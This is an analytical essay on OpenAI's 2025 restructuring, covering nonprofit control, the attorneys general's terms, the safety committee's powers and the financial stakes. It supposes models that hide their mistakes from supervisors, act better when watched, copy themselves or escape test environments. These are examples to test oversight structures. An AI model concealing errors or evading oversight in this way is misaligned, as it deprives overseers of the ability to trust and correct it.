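Hinton's part is even harder to isolate. He was one of 35 signatories, and other people made the legal arguments. His most plausible contribution was publicity. Bonta and Jennings are elected officials, and they may have found it more awkward to accept a plan that a Nobel laureate in the field had publicly opposed. But nobody in either office is known to have said so, and OpenAI did not mention him when it explained its decision. The correspondence between OpenAI and the two offices would be better evidence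 than the timing of events. Bengio's known criticism came in June, after the reversal, so it can't have been a cause.

### The reply of 12 May

A week after the announcement, the April letter's organisers wrote to the attorneys general again. Only five people signed this time: Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Michael Dorff of UCLA, and Vivian Dong, who worked with Whitmer. Hinton did not sign, so this letter is not evidence of what he thought of the new plan.

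Not For Private Gain (2025), as the group called itself, wrote that the plan "might be a step in the right direction". They were pleased that OpenAI seemed to have given up on changing the charity's purpose. But they went through their six safeguards again and found little improvement. The removal of the profit cap, previously a rumour, was now certain. The answers on independent directors, ownership of AGI and the stop-and-assist commitment had not changed. Most of the reply concerned the other two safeguards, which were the priority of the mission over profit and the attorneys general's power to enforce it.

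Their objection began with the PBC directors' duty to balance the mission against profit, which would apply even to directors the nonprofit had chosen. They pointed out that if the directors decided this duty required them to favour profit, the nonprofit could not solve the problem by replacing them, because the new directors would have the same duty and face the same facts.

They also argued that the power to choose directors is much weaker than the power to manage a company. They quoted *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court decision, which calls shareholders' control "often latent and indirect". Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions such as mergers. Even a majority of the votes does not by itself give a shareholder "active control". When the reply appeared, OpenAI had reportedly not decided whether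 the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors.

The attorneys general would lose power as a result, because they had authority over the business only through the nonprofit's directors. If those directors' only role was to choose the PBC's board, an attorney general could challenge little beyond that choice.

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that can do most of an accountant's job. In testing, it occasionally hides its mistakes from its supervisors, and the researchers want three months to find out why. Selling it during those months would bring in $2 billion. Six of the PBC's nine directors vote to release the model now because the errors are rare and the customers are waiting, but the nonprofit's board thinks they are wrong.

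The nonprofit could have ordered the company to wait under the 2019 structure, but not under the May plan, on the default rules the authors examined. It could instead try to replace the six directors, and the new ones would have to weigh the same $2 billion against the same uncertain danger. They might well choose to wait, because a duty to balance does not oblige them to choose profit. But if they also voted for release, an attorney general could not sue them for it. At most, the attorney general could accuse the nonprofit's directors of neglecting the mission by leaving the company's directors in place, and by then the model would probably be on sale.

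Taylor at first expected the same nine people to sit on both boards. They would have to put the mission first as directors of the charity, but balance it against profit as directors of the PBC. If they got that balance wrong, they would be unlikely to use the charity's power to dismiss themselves from the PBC's board.

The paper probably understates how much the power to dismiss directors can do. Directors who know they can lose their seats will usually ask what the controlling shareholder wants before they vote. But Altman's quick return after the board fired him in November 2023 is a reason not to rely too much on that power.

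The authors did not ask for the old structure back in every detail. They wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that shareholders' interests come second. They also wanted one of two ways to enforce this:

- the nonprofit gets at least the powers it had under the business's existing operating agreement, including the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, with protection against later changes or dilution;
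- or the certificate creates some other system of oversight, at least as independent and strong as that of the attorneys general.

Delaware law lets a company put such terms in its certificate, so the request was practical. The authors had few details of the plan, so they assumed OpenAI would promise nothing beyond the default rules and judged the plan on that basis. They were arguing for better terms, and OpenAI could answer part of their criticism by offering some.

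### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers did offer some, in a 13-page letter to Bonta. They were replying to the petition of 9 April, not to the April letter. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". Significant decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company, would also need its consent.

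These were improvements on the default rules. Oreskovic had asked whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's control as OpenAI raised more money. A sole right to appoint directors would protect that control much better than ordinary votes, as long as nobody could amend it later. The right to consent to significant decisions is less clear. The lawyers gave two examples of such decisions, and neither was the release of a dangerous model.

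The lawyers conceded nothing on the main objection. They confirmed that PBC directors would have the usual duty to balance competing interests, and presented this as combining accountability to investors with "fidelity to OpenAI's mission". But the existing structure already put the mission first, as they explained in the same letter, and they did not say why OpenAI could not write that priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

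Much of the letter was a defence against the petitioners' legal claims. The lawyers argued that:

- the nonprofit was not converting into a company, so the health cases of the 1990s were irrelevant, and in any case rested on a statute about health facilities;
- the charity's assets were mainly its interests in the for-profit, and nobody had diverted those to private use;
- charities often work through businesses they control, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company that makes the Firefox browser.

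The health statute is a good point against the petition. Mozilla is a less helpful comparison because its foundation owns the whole company, so the company's directors have no outside investors to consider.

The lawyers also accused the petitioners of "factual misconceptions" for writing that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. As Obsolete noted, this was the publicly understood plan when the petitioners wrote it. OpenAI had changed the plan by the time the lawyers objected.

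Musk's name appears nearly twenty times in the letter, according to Obsolete. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful critics, "many of whom, including Elon Musk, stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", had sponsored a false story about the company. They added that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI’s competitors".

The lawyers offered no evidence that the petitioners shared an interest with Musk. The petitioners had used his bid to put a minimum price on the charity's assets, and some of their arguments overlapped with his, but that does not show a shared interest. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained to Obsolete that OpenAI was implying "that we are working with Musk" while also emailing coalition members to propose a partnership. Not For Private Gain, which the letter did not address, told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked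 for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. An association with Musk would have been especially odd for Hinton, who had welcomed the April letter partly because it had nothing to do with Musk.

### The questions of August 2025

By summer, OpenAI had told the public and Bonta more than it had in December but had left out some of the terms that mattered most to its critics. On 4 August, Hinton and the other signatories asked the company seven questions in an open letter that Encode (2025) announced. They wanted "at least a basic level of transparency" about how the restructuring would affect OpenAI's legal commitments to the public. According to Futurism, one question was whether OpenAI would keep its "legal duty to prioritize" humanity over profit.

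OpenAI had already partly answered that question on 15 May, when its lawyers confirmed the duty to balance but did not rule out a special clause putting the mission first. In its May announcement and letter, OpenAI also addressed the other safeguards in dispute since April, but some of its answers were much better than others.

| Issue | What OpenAI had said by 15 May 2025 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
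| Nonprofit control | It appoints and removes the PBC's directors and consents to significant decisions | Whether it could stop the release of a model |
| The nonprofit's stake | It will be a large shareholder | The number of shares, and any payment for giving up direct management |
| Profit caps | They will go | Whether the public would get anything in exchange, beyond the nonprofit's shares |
| Independent directors | The nonprofit's board will keep an independent majority | Whether the same rule would apply to the PBC |
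| Ownership of AGI | The nonprofit will have access to the PBC's technology | Whether AGI would still belong to the nonprofit |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Nothing specific | Whether the PBC would have to honour it |

Obsolete took the answer on technology to mean that the nonprofit would no longer own the technology and would only license it, as OpenAI's commercial partners do, and raised this as a concern. This probably exaggerates the change for existing products, because OpenAI had moved its staff and work into the for-profit in 2019. The change could be large for AGI, because Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern it. In his May 2025 letter he wrote that some people in OpenAI's early days thought AI should stay with "a few trusted people", and that he now wanted AGI to "directly empower everyone". That suggests AGI would be a product for sale, or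 at least one that millions of people use, but it doesn't settle who would own it or decide when it was safe to release.

The signatories could not compel OpenAI to answer, but Bonta and Jennings could make some of the answers a condition of letting the restructuring proceed. They were still negotiating in August.

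## What did the attorneys general require in October 2025?

On 5 September 2025, a month after Hinton and the other August signatories put their questions to OpenAI, Bonta and Jennings wrote to its board to warn about risks to children who use ChatGPT. A 16-year-old Californian had died by suicide in April after long conversations with the chatbot, and his parents had sued OpenAI and Altman in August. The attorneys general's letter cited a young Californian's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

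A group of 44 attorneys general had sent OpenAI and other technology companies a similar warning on 25 August. Bonta and Jennings had extra power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it. They told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. They also reminded the directors that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. They had met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, earlier that week, and the two sides were still negotiating when the letter arrived.

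OpenAI promised parental controls and began work on software to predict a user's age. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta was encouraged but noted that the company had an incentive beyond user safety to make such changes. The article pointed to the review that he and Jennings were conducting.

The final terms contain only one short commitment on the subject, that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It includes no standard or deadline, so an attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken it. The September letter may have had more influence on the other safety terms, but Jennings's office said that since her review began in 2024, she had wanted the safety mission to come first.

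### The legal form of the settlement

Bonta's office and OpenAI's nonprofit signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) dated 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), four of the people behind the April letter counted 20 concessions in the two documents.

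No court approved either document. Neither attorney general had sued, so no judge decided whether the restructuring endangered the charity's purpose, whether it violated the rule in *Oberly v. Kirby*, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price. The April signatories' main legal claim has therefore not been tested in court.

The California document works much like a contract. OpenAI made a series of representations about its new structure, and in return Bonta agreed not to object. His agreement held only if OpenAI had given him all the important facts, its business had not changed materially, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. Ending the memorandum requires both parties' consent, and any dispute about it goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta also reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had hidden an important fact, he could presumably argue that he was free to object.

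Jennings listed OpenAI's commitments as conditions of her statement, and they are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph and listed only two commitments unique to California's: OpenAI must keep both its headquarters in the state, and the nonprofit's charitable assets there must benefit Californians. California's memorandum also opens with several lines about jobs and tax revenue, which have little to do with whether AGI benefits all of humanity.

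The memorandum applies only to its parties, so former employees, ChatGPT users and critics such as Hinton could complain to Bonta about a broken commitment but probably couldn't sue over it.

### When must the directors ignore profit?

Not For Private Gain thought the most important concession was that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The rule is both a commitment to two states and part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its governing document. In May, Not For Private Gain had asked for the mission to come first in every decision.

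In the earlier example of an accounting model that hides its mistakes, the PBC's directors could not consider what $2 billion in lost sales would cost shareholders when deciding whether to delay for three months.

A director could still give weight to the $2 billion by arguing that it pays for the mission, whatever it does for shareholders. OpenAI has argued since 2018 that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turns out, and staying there is expensive. The director might even be sincere, but an attorney general who read the minutes afterwards would find it hard to tell this reasoning from an ordinary preference for profit.

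The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security issues". The phrase covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. It clearly includes a decision to release a model that failed a safety test, and presumably excludes the price of a ChatGPT subscription. It is less clear whether it covers how much computing power safety researchers receive, the subject of one of the promises OpenAI reportedly broke. The letter expressed regret that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying. Where the rule does not apply, the directors have the usual duty to balance shareholders' interests against the mission.

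### What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

The committee is part of the nonprofit's board and must remain so. The October terms require the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt the release of a model or AI system.

The committee can hold back a model even if it meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. For example, a new model might stay below the threshold for help with biological weapons, but testers might notice that it behaves better when it seems to detect that it is being watched. The framework might have no threshold for that problem, but the committee could still hold the model back until someone understood the behavior.

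The committee's power over a model before its release is less clear. It oversees the "development and deployment" of models, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is a halt to their release. The deception and self-copying that worry Bengio could happen inside the company before any customer used the system. An order to stop training might count as a "mitigation measure", but someone with Bengio's concerns would want that power stated explicitly.

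The nonprofit's board had already set out these powers in a resolution of September 2024, which was still not public when the letter's authors wrote their verdict. According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. Bonta and Jennings kept the committee out of the PBC and made its powers harder to weaken quietly. The nonprofit must notify California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI must also promptly give Bonta's office a copy of the contract with the PBC.

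The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair when the restructuring took effect. The chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives all the information that PBC directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board in November 2025. So to stop a release, Kolter's colleagues on the committee would have to vote to block a company they also directed. This conflict is probably less serious on safety than on other subjects, because on safety they may consider only the mission in either role.

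Lack of time may be a bigger problem. The letter said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to supervise a company with thousands of employees, and that the committee should have full-time staff and outside experts. Under the October terms, the PBC must provide, free of charge, whatever staff, research, models and other services the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the terms don't require anyone to hire staff for the committee unless the nonprofit asks.

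### Who can dismiss the company's directors?

The nonprofit controls the PBC through shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the PBC's directors.

Summaries of the settlement differ on who can remove those directors. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* says the nonprofit has "exclusive authority to appoint and remove" them. Not For Private Gain, citing the PBC's certificate of incorporation, wrote that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

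Not For Private Gain is almost certainly right. The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint directors, but only "the power" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its summary. Mondaq seems to have applied "sole" to both powers.

The shareholders' power would be hard to use while the nonprofit opposed it. The nonprofit holds 26 percent of the shares, which leaves 74 percent for everyone else. If votes follow shares, the others would need

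66.7 ÷ 74 = 0.90,

so about 90 percent of their shares would have to vote for dismissal. The nonprofit could defeat the attempt with the support of holders of another 7.4 percent of the company. If later share sales cut the nonprofit's stake to 15 percent, the others would need only about 78 percent of their shares to agree.

On a board of nine, investors could vote out three directors in a year, but the nonprofit would choose all three replacements. Still, the possibility of removal gives directors a reason to avoid angering nearly every large investor. Under the exclusive arrangement that Mondaq described, only the nonprofit could have removed them.

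The nonprofit can use its own power much more easily, since its board can dismiss a PBC director with an ordinary vote. But the overlap between the boards is a greater problem here than in safety decisions, because directors who put profit too far ahead of the mission would have to dismiss themselves. Bonta and Jennings required directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on the duties of each role. The training might clear up confusion about those duties, but it won't do much to make a reluctant director admit a mistake.

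The nonprofit also lost its direct power over the chief executive, which its board had used to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The October terms mention no power to dismiss the PBC's executives, so the nonprofit would have to persuade the company's directors to do it or replace them with others who would.

### How independent do the directors have to be?

By 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Two such directors would still be a small minority, but the second could propose a vote against the company's wishes, and Kolter could support it.

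The two states worded this condition slightly differently. Delaware wanted any two directors who were not on the PBC's board. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI could not comply by recruiting a newcomer and would have to take an existing director off the PBC's board. It could also mean anyone on the nonprofit's board when the deadline arrives. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not designated anyone by September 2026.

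Most of the PBC's directors must also be independent. They can't be employees or managers, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". On its face, this test is much stricter than OpenAI's old one, which covered only equity. A director whose own company sold services to OpenAI should not qualify as independent.

However, the PBC's board decides which relationships are serious enough to count. The letter raised this concern, saying that some of the directors OpenAI already called independent had business links that could bias them. It asked the attorneys general to check the board's decisions. Only independent directors may sit on the PBC's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, so a generous reading of "independent" would weaken those committees too.

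### The Charter and its stop-and-assist commitment

The terms also kept OpenAI's 2018 Charter, though their wording is weaker than most descriptions of it. Under the California memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but a company can publish a document and do little to follow it. Jennings's office wrote more firmly that the PBC would be "using the principles" in the Charter, and one of her lawyers told the Financial Times that this was among the key concessions.

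The Charter matters mainly because of the stop-and-assist commitment. The letter welcomed its return but noted that OpenAI had not put it in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. An attorney general could still cite the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires. A breach would be hard to prove, because someone would first have to show that a rival was close to AGI, shared OpenAI's values and cared enough about safety.

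### What must OpenAI tell the attorneys general?

Before May 2025, critics could only guess which decisions would need the nonprofit's consent. The memorandum lists six. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create most kinds of new shares that can vote on directors;
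- make other changes that would particularly harm the nonprofit's rights as holder of the Class N shares.

There is an exception for ordinary voting shares that the PBC issues to buy another company. A large acquisition could therefore shrink the nonprofit's 26 percent stake without the nonprofit's approval, though the nonprofit would keep its power to appoint directors. Its board may also give up the Class N shares, which carry that power.

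The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares or a move out of California. That is a short time to study a deal worth billions of dollars, but the period starts only once the notice includes all the important facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice requirement does not include a veto, and an attorney general who objects to a proposal still has to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

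Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, although Delaware law doesn't require PBCs to report to the public.

OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations for these meetings, but the memorandum does not specifically mention safety incidents. If a model escaped its test environment, for example, OpenAI might wait until the next quarterly meeting to report it. The attorney general would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous decision if OpenAI had to report such an event within days.

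It is hard to say whether this oversight is stronger than what existed before 2025. An attorney general could once challenge almost any decision about OpenAI's business. Now the strongest grounds for a lawsuit would be that the nonprofit chose or kept bad directors, that the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or that OpenAI broke one of the specific terms. According to the letter, the narrower power might still produce more supervision in practice, since the states had hardly used the wider one and now had regular meetings and a list of terms to check. That seems right for routine matters, but losing the wider power would be serious if OpenAI did something harmful that the terms did not cover.

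### How much did the nonprofit receive?

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of

$130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion

for the whole company. In January 2025 the Financial Times had reported a stake of about $30 billion, which the letter's authors converted to between 9 and 19 percent, depending on which valuation they used. By September 2026 they put the nonprofit's holding at close to $200 billion. The October terms mention no separate payment for giving up direct management of the business, so if the nonprofit received anything for that, it must be part of the shares and the warrant.

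The warrant is a right to receive more shares later. In its own account of the structure, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years". The letter's authors took this to mean a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years. Either way, a share price that reaches ten times its starting level in exactly 15 years has to grow by

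10^(1/15) − 1 = 0.166,

or about 16.6 percent a year. Even with no new shares, OpenAI would then be worth $5 trillion.

The letter warned that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. A three-month delay is small over 15 years, so the warrant should make little difference unless a delay would make OpenAI lose its place among the leading companies. The rule on safety decisions should also help, because the nonprofit is a stockholder, and if directors read the rule literally, they can't consider the value of its shares either.

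### Was that worth more than the profit cap?

Under the old profit cap, the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the investors' limits. To compare the two arrangements, treat all the money OpenAI will ever pay its owners as a single sum V, and call the investors' combined limit C. Leave out the warrant and the small ordinary stake that the nonprofit had before, which Reuters put at about 2 percent in 2023. The nonprofit would receive

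V − C under the old structure, once V is larger than C, and 0.26 × V under the new one.

The two are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74. If OpenAI eventually pays out $5 trillion, the new structure gives the nonprofit $1.3 trillion. If the investors' limits added up to $1 trillion, the old structure would have given it $4 trillion, which is $2.7 trillion more. If they added up to $4 trillion, the old structure would have given it only $1 trillion, so the nonprofit is better off now, even without the warrant.

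Nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can say which case is closer to the truth, because OpenAI had not published the caps or the number of shares in the warrant when the restructuring took effect. A full comparison would also need the probability of each level of success and an allowance for new shares that OpenAI may sell. The new structure does pay the charity far more if OpenAI has only ordinary success. At a value of $500 billion, with none of the caps reached, a 2 percent stake would have been worth $10 billion. The risk is that the charity gave up the most in the situation the cap was meant for, where AGI makes its owners enormously rich.

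The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and possibly over $500 billion. He thought it obvious that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit. If the nonprofit ended up with $130 billion, a loss of more than $250 billion would mean its old rights were worth at least $380 billion, or 76 percent of a $500 billion company. A loss of over $500 billion would be possible only if the company were worth more than $500 billion. Mowshowitz left the full calculation to others, and the published numbers are not enough to do it properly.

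One of Jennings's aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Advisers to the attorneys general, including Moelis, may well have seen the missing numbers. According to the letter, which was written without those numbers, the deal was "a loss for the public" unless the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, which the letter described as unlikely.

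### Which of the April letter's safeguards survived?

*Not for Private Gain* had asked the attorneys general to preserve all six safeguards in the 2019 structure, but the October 2025 terms preserved only one in full.

| Safeguard | Result | What the October 2025 terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Partly met | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance it against profit elsewhere |
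| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Partly met | The nonprofit's directors still have this duty, but they no longer manage the business |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Lost | The nonprofit has 26 percent of the shares and a warrant instead |
| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Met | The PBC must have an independent majority, though its own board judges who is independent |
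| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | The nonprofit can use the PBC's technology but has no special right to govern AGI |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Partly met | The PBC publishes the Charter, but the commitment is not in its certificate |

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain marked this commitment as kept, but "partly met" seems fairer because the same assessment noted that the commitment did not yet legally bind the public benefit corporation.

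The nonprofit lost more control over AGI than the table suggests. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market if that was best for humanity. The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on the day of the restructuring ended that exclusion. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but Microsoft isn't a party to the California memorandum. The letter admitted that investors in a public share offering would have found it hard to accept a company whose most valuable product belonged to a charity, but it still called the change "a poignant loss" because governing AGI was the reason for having a nonprofit.

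Bonta and Jennings also removed none of the directors who had approved the earlier plans, although the April signatories had asked them to remove any who had compromised the board's decision.

### How did the two sides judge the result?

The letter described the outcome as much better than the plan of December 2024, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". The first judgement compares the deal with what OpenAI had proposed, and the second with what the charity already had. Whitmer took much the same view in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, contrasting the concessions with the "flagrant misappropriation" in the first plan. The interview's title and that of Obsolete's report on the settlement, *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*, each describe about half of what happened.

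Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the deal and called the restructuring "impermissible". It had already urged the attorneys general to refuse an earlier version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, so a larger stake was unlikely to have satisfied it. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

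Weissman objects to how people use power, and no wording in a memorandum could have resolved that objection. He overlooked Altman's dismissal, but it was reversed in less than a week, which supports his case more than it refutes it. Better evidence against him came in May 2026, when Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two releases.

Other critics objected to the details of the deal, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and found it "full of holes", according to its headline. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in a statement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025) that it had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general, and that both the company and the public were "better for them".

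Jennings said she was pleased that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", after what she called a long and intensive negotiation. Her description is accurate for safety decisions, but most of the company's business decisions remain subject to the duty to balance. Her office therefore overstated the commitments when it announced that they would ensure the primacy of the mission "throughout the OpenAI enterprise". Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

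Neither Hinton nor Bengio signed the November verdict, and no public reaction from either man to the October terms was found. In April, Hinton had argued that OpenAI should carry out its mission rather than enrich its investors. The settlement is a mixed result by that standard, because OpenAI's directors must now ignore investors' interests when deciding whether a model is safe, but investors' earnings are no longer capped. Bengio had doubted that commercial labs would keep to their missions at all, and he would presumably want to see the committee refuse a profitable release before changing his mind.

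## Have the October 2025 terms worked?

### Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, about six months after the restructuring. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had donated to OpenAI on the understanding that it would remain a charity working for the public, and that its leaders broke it by building a business that enriched investors.

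After a three-week trial, an advisory jury, whose opinion does not bind the judge, found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The deadline for such a claim usually depends on when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the conduct. An appeal could reopen the question of timing, but a successful appeal would only revive the claim.

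Even a victory for Musk might not have settled the argument over the restructuring. He relied on what OpenAI's founders had told him as a donor, while the signatories of the April 2025 letter relied on the directors' duty to pursue the purpose stated in the charity's articles. He had also sued more than a year before the October terms existed, so the trial did not directly test whether OpenAI had kept them.

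Hinton had been glad that the April letter did not involve Musk, and the verdict suggests a practical reason to keep the two efforts separate. A court can reject Musk's claims because he delayed, but his delay should not stop an attorney general from suing on the public's behalf. Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears to have commented publicly on the verdict.

The trial made OpenAI's directors answer questions under oath, and OpenAI's opponents used the testimony. In May the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the nonprofit's board had enough protection against conflicts of interest. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Orson Aguilar of the coalition said it was "increasingly clear" that securing independent governance fell to Bonta.

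### The five tests of November 2025

Just after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain listed five tests that would show within a year whether OpenAI took its new structure seriously. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's progress in early September, a few days before the company passed one of the tests.

| Test | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors manage their dual loyalties | Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, and by early September OpenAI had not explained how they handle conflicts |
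| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Met on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline |
| The nonprofit has an independent chief executive | No appointment by early September |
| The Safety and Security Committee has its own staff | No public sign of any by early September |
| OpenAI tells the public how the structure works | Key documents still unpublished in early September |

The new director is Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He advises a US government centre that evaluates advanced AI models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations, so the government loses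 some of his expertise.

California's wording could mean that the second director had to come from the existing board. OpenAI seems to have read it that way, because it had written that a second director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board". Christiano came from outside, so nobody left the PBC's board. On the strictest reading, OpenAI has not done what it promised. But a safety researcher who has never sat on the company's board is probably more independent than a director who spent a year on both boards, and Bonta would gain little by objecting.

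*OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the deadline but calls it the bare minimum. It says the appointment may have been a public relations move, since it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The assessment correctly notes that two directors out of 11 can't outvote the rest. Christiano's seat on the committee matters more, because the committee can hold back a model without winning a vote of the PBC's board.

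### Staff and a chief executive

The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who runs the nonprofit's grants for helping society withstand harm from AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health and science grants. Not For Private Gain praised both appointments but found nobody whose job was to help the nonprofit supervise the company.

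At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, which nobody expects the nonprofit to do, so his answer is not an admission that it has stopped supervising the PBC. But his answer is an odd description of a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety. Four months later, the announcement of Christiano's appointment explained more fully that the nonprofit controls the company and that the nonprofit's committee governs safety across both.

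The grants have also been slow. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of full operation, about 0.5 percent of a holding worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation, which is a charity with stricter rules, would have to spend about 5 percent, or $10 billion. One reason for the slow pace may be that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. But Altman told Time in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the nonprofit, whose purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, had a few months at most to hire a chief executive before AGI arrived.

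### How much can outsiders check?

In September, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mainly because nothing suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially noncompliant, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. Christiano has since settled one of those two.

The five terms include keeping the headquarters in California, leaving the Charter on the website and not changing the mission. Outsiders can check these in a few minutes, but they can't check whether directors attend their training on dual loyalties or whether executives meet Bonta's staff every quarter. The count is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has not openly defied the terms, but weak evidence that supervision works.

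OpenAI could answer several of the remaining questions by publishing documents it already has. It had not released the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security issues". By early September, the PBC had not published its first annual report on the mission, though it still had time to do so. Not For Private Gain asked the PBC to cover eight subjects in the report, including whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon and what OpenAI had done to prepare for its stop-and-assist commitment.

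The critics disagree about whether OpenAI's mission has changed. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI "quietly dropped" references to safety from its mission during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. They are probably referring to different texts. OpenAI has reworded its public mission statement several times, but the purpose in its 2020 articles did not contain the word "safely". The report card also blames OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but at least one, the superalignment team, was gone by 2024.

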